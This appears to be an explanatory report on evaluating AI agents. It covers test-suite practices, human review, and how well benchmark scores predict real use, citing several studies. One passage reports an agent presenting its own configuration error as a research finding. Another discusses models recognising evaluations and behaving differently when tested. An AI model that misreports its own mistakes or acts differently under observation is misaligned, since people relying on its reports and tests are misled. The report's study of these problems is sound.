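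Hasan and colleagues collected about 127,000 test functions from 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications built on them, then classified a random sample of 759 by hand. Only about 1% tested a prompt, and about 5% tested the model's part of the work. Tools and similar resources accounted for 30% of the tests in frameworks and 39% in applications. According to the paper's abstract, tools and workflows together receive over 70% of the testing effort. In the detailed results, their share reaches 65% for frameworks and 76% for applications only if it includes two more groups, which cover things like logs, outputs and rate limits.

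The 1% figure may understate how often developers test prompts. The researchers assigned each test to one main component, so a test of a whole workflow could exercise the prompt without counting as a prompt test. They also counted a function only once, even if it ran 200 test pairs from a file. The study covered only Python files whose names begin with "test_", so it missed evaluations that developers keep elsewhere.

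Neither study could include private suites or evaluations on hosted platforms. A company might publish its agent's code and unit tests but keep its evaluation data private because it may contain customers' messages. Dai and colleagues also recorded only whether a project contained such material, not whether anyone still ran it. The finding that developers concentrate on the predictable parts of an agent is still plausible, because those parts are the easiest to test. It also fits the heavy use of mocks in harness tests.

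For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses, 86 of them about agents in production or pilot use. Only 31 people answered the question about how they evaluate these agents. Of those, 74% used human evaluation, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rule-based checks. The paper reports the 74% as the share of agents that rely mainly on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so it shows only how many used human evaluation at all. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the 95% interval for that figure would be about 57% to 86%.

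In the interviews, 15 of the 20 teams had no set of tasks with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. The other five had built their own set, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Most of the teams were in the Americas, and the researchers found many participants through their own networks and events, so neither sample represents all companies.

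LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* gives a higher figure. In its survey of 1,340 people in late 2025, 52.4% said their organisation ran evaluations on test sets. LangChain sells evaluation software, and its respondents may be unusually interested in the subject. The two results also aren't directly comparable, because a team with a few informal test questions might answer yes to LangChain but not meet Pan and colleagues' definition.

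### Why do many teams rely on people?

The price of running tests doesn't explain small suites well. At the 2024 prices used earlier for the shop's release rule, one run of 50 pairs costs about $30. Using an expensive LLM judge would add about $4, based on the price of nearly $79 per 1,000 verdicts that Hasan and colleagues cite. But a team that ran the whole suite on every change would pay nearly $700 a day if it made 20 changes a day. Hasan and colleagues suggest leaving the slow, expensive checks for nightly runs.

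Finding out the right answers can take a lot of work. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, including one in insurance, spent months collecting and labelling data with experts. The insurance team learns about some of its agent's mistakes only after they cause financial losses or delay the approval of patients' treatment. Coding agents are easier to evaluate because developers can compile the code and run its tests.

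Evaluations take more work when the product changes. One team in the same study gives each client different tools and local wording, so a test suite written for one client doesn't fit the next. The team behind Bolt, an agent that builds apps, took three months to create its evaluation system after the agent was in wide use. These figures are from 2025. Coding agents have since made evaluation software easier to write, but they can't decide what a client wants.

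Some teams prefer human review, often with good reason. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. At one company, an agent recommends fixes for technical faults and engineers carry them out. If an expert checks every result, a wrong one may waste only a few minutes. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a necessary adaptation to language models, because people notice qualities that are hard to specify in advance. Twelve of their 19 interviewees began with such checks, and some later turned what they noticed into written criteria.

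That argument works best for matters of taste and for new products, and less well when a team changes something that already works. A person who approves today's refunds can catch today's mistakes, but can't tell how the next model would have handled last month's requests. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break their agents. Even a small regression suite would help such a team find what an upgrade had broken, and reviewers' daily corrections could supply many of its first pairs.

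## Does passing the tests predict success in real use?

A team runs its test suite to find out how well an agent will work for real users. Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts a later outcome. For an agent, it depends on whether the pass rate is close to the success rate in real use and whether the version that scores higher also serves users better. If two versions of the refund agent pass 95% and 90% of the tests but succeed with 80% and 70% of customers, the suite overstates both success rates but ranks the versions correctly.

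The most direct evidence would be a comparison of a company's test suite scores with the results of its A/B tests, which randomly give different users different versions of the agent. Companies seem to publish very few such comparisons. The best substitutes are studies in which people judged the same work that the tests graded.

### Code that passes but isn't ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports on an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the programmers' tests, which it never saw, 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none of the 15 could be merged as it stood.

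Four of those attempts passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one still got part of the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time a programmer had taken to do the whole task. These are rough guesses by people who don't maintain the projects. Both projects are large and unusually strict, and the agent used a basic harness.

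METR (2026) repeated the comparison with people who decide what gets merged. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches (sets of code changes) for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, without being told who had written them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all of them years before. Because merge decisions are evidently noisy, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

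On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even allowing for noise, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. That seems fair here, because maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of them.

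The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

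The apparent size of the gap depends on what counts as success. Someone who only wants the bug fixed would accept some patches that a maintainer rejects for style.

### When the customer is a real person

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent passed 63.6% of the τ-bench tasks with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Simulating the customer could therefore, by itself, inflate the pass rate by as much as 14 points.

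The participants also judged whether each conversation had succeeded. They rated 67% of the conversations that passed the benchmark as full successes, and 71% of those that failed. On this evidence, passing the benchmark was almost useless for predicting whether participants thought the job was done.

The customers weren't necessarily right, since they couldn't see the database, and a customer who gets a refund that the policy forbids will probably be pleased. Some of the passes they marked down may have been correct refusals, which the survey recorded as a kind of "no". Flawed tasks in τ-bench also account for some of the disagreement. Still, a shop that cares about both correct refunds and satisfied customers has to measure them separately.

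Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks that an agent had passed 50% of the time, on average, with a simulated user. With participants in the United States, it passed 45.2% of the time, but the differences were much larger within individual groups of tasks. The agent had failed the hardest tasks in all five simulated runs, yet it passed them 30.8% of the time with people. It passed only 39.0% of the time with people on tasks it had passed in three of five simulated runs.

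Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks is to be expected, because the researchers picked those tasks for their bad results in a few runs, and those results were partly bad luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the drop from 60% to 39%, but there were only three tasks at each level, so other tasks may not show the same drop.

### Whole projects judged by people

According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the index consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. One project asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and the only input file is a voiceover. The index uses human judges instead of test pairs. They compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good.

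Scores on the index have risen quickly. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

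By early 2026, the best models were passing about 80% of SWE-bench Verified while completing under 5% of these projects. A high score on one kind of task can therefore be a poor predictor of success on another, though the gap doesn't measure how wrong the coding tests are, because the two figures cover different work. Lack of revision doesn't explain the low scores on the projects. In the center's runs of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a second agent criticised each piece of work and the first revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out.

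A score that gives partial credit can make an agent's work look more usable than it is, because someone may have to find and fix the parts that fail. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

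Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping a task that models pass lowers the average, so 65% somewhat understates how much of Epoch's work models can do. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch's index of general capabilities.

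### Why results differ after release

Unwritten requirements are a common reason that agents pass tests but fail in real use, along with flawed tests and kinds of request that nobody tested. OpenAI points out that programmers wrote the problem descriptions and code in SWE-bench for people who could discuss them at length. An agent that sees only the description may not know how the project's documentation should be written, which a regular contributor would know.

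Some requirements are so obvious that nobody thinks to test them. One Remote Labor Index project asked for a bathroom design, with a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator, rather than the model, to make an attractive picture. A program that only checked that both files existed would have passed this work.

An agent's success also depends on who uses it. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The gap was 19 points among people aged 55 and over, although the AAVE group had only 22 participants. If a shop attracts new customers, its agent's success rate could therefore fall even though the agent hasn't changed. The same can happen when the shop's data change, for example when it starts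 selling items in sets.

Real jobs are often longer than test tasks and less self-contained. If a customer needs five things done and the agent has an independent 95% chance of doing each one correctly, it will get all five right only 77% of the time. An early mistake can also spoil later work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

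Task length alone doesn't explain failure. On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate didn't fall as tasks took professionals longer. The agents tested couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they could finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. What a test suite leaves out may matter more than how long its tasks are. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index and two similar benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but warn that even these tasks are too well defined for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

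Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This differs from contamination because the model needn't have seen the task before. Unrealistic details may be enough to reveal the test, such as a shop with only four orders in its database and a customer who answers every question in one neat sentence. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document it published about the model's abilities and risks, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026).

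Suspecting a test could raise or lower a model's ordinary pass rate. The model might check the policy more carefully than it would for a real customer, or it might take less care because no real money is involved. The system card's finding doesn't show how much, if at all, recognising a test changes functional scores. The suite's scores can't show this on their own either, since an agent that was careful only in tests would score the same as one that was always careful. The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by using copies of real conversations, with personal details replaced, and a database of realistic size. It can also check whether the agent looks up orders before refunding them as often in live use as in tests.

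### Can a wrong pass rate still rank versions correctly?

Defenders of test suites can argue that even if the pass rate doesn't match success in real use, a team mostly needs to know which version is better. If a suite overstates every version's success rate by ten points, the team shouldn't promise customers the pass rate, but it can still release the better version. This argument works as long as the suite's errors affect the versions about equally.

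The Center for AI Safety has evidence in its favour. It built an LLM judge for the Remote Labor Index, an agent that opens the files in the proper applications and decides whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate matched people's on four earlier models, about 3%. On the newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | People | LLM judge |
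|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Yet the judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. Much of that agreement comes from telling the two new models apart from the weaker old ones, which is easy. The judge's scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only two projects out of 240. Teams usually have to choose between versions that are about this close.

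METR's maintainers provide a counterexample. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) at which the model succeeds half the time:

| Model | By the tests | By the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
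| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 ranks first both by the tests and by the maintainers' judgments. GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but joint last by the maintainers, who often rejected its patches for code quality, which the tests didn't measure and which differed between models. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks take a similar amount of time, so the order of the middle three models is uncertain.

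It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

Two test suites can rank agents differently even when both contain professional work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Fable 5.2 made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index while Opus 5.5 kept a lead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, where a judge rates the finished work. Mowshowitz uses Opus 5.5 for editing and Fable 5.2 for harder projects, which is reasonable because the better agent depends on the job.

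The two studies with simulated customers each used only one agent with human participants, so neither shows whether simulated users would rank several agents as people do. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

A test suite is probably more reliable for comparing two versions of one agent than for comparing different models, because versions that share a model tend to share its faults. Even so, Anthropic's evaluations missed the drop in Claude Code's quality in April 2026. The more a team tunes its agent to one suite, the less reliable the suite's rankings become, since some changes will raise the score without improving the agent.

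### What live evidence adds

Anthropic's guide recommends combining automated evaluations with several sources of evidence from real use. Each catches something the suite can miss.

Monitoring records what the live agent does, such as its errors, response times and refunds. If the number of refunds doubles in a day, the shop can investigate even if no test pair covers the cause. But monitoring doesn't compare results with expected ones, so a wrongful refund of $45 looks just like a correct one in the records. It also reveals problems only after customers have encountered them.

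An A/B test can show whether a change made customers better off. Because the shop assigns customers at random, a busy week or a new product affects both groups alike. But the test needs many customers. If the shop could judge every conversation correctly, detecting a fall from 95% success to 90% would take about 430 customers per version. It will more likely count something easier, such as how many customers write again within a week. Suppose 20% of well-served customers and 60% of badly served ones write again. The same fall in success would then raise the rate only from 22% to 24%, and the shop would need about 6,900 customers per version to detect it reliably. Even then, the shop wouldn't learn from the result what had gone wrong.

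User feedback reveals problems nobody foresaw and provides real examples of them. But it is sparse and skewed towards severe failures, and few people explain what went wrong. Customers who receive too much money seldom complain, so feedback will reveal wrongful refusals much more often than wrongful refunds.

Reading transcripts can fill that gap, because a reviewer who knows the policy can spot the wrongful refund and see which step led to it. Anthropic recommends reading a sample every week. The work is slow, and reviewers get tired and notice different things.

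The shop can also use transcript review to check how well its test suite predicts success in real use. Suppose it draws 200 live conversations at random, and someone grades them by the same standard as the test pairs. If 170 are correct, the estimated success rate in use is 85%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 89%. A 95% pass rate on the suite would then overstate real success, and the shop could use the 30 failures to decide which pairs to add.

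Checking whether the suite ranks releases in the same order as the live results takes longer, because each release provides only one comparison. Even if the two were unrelated, they would put three releases in the same order one time in six, so a match could easily be luck. With five releases, that would happen one time in 120.
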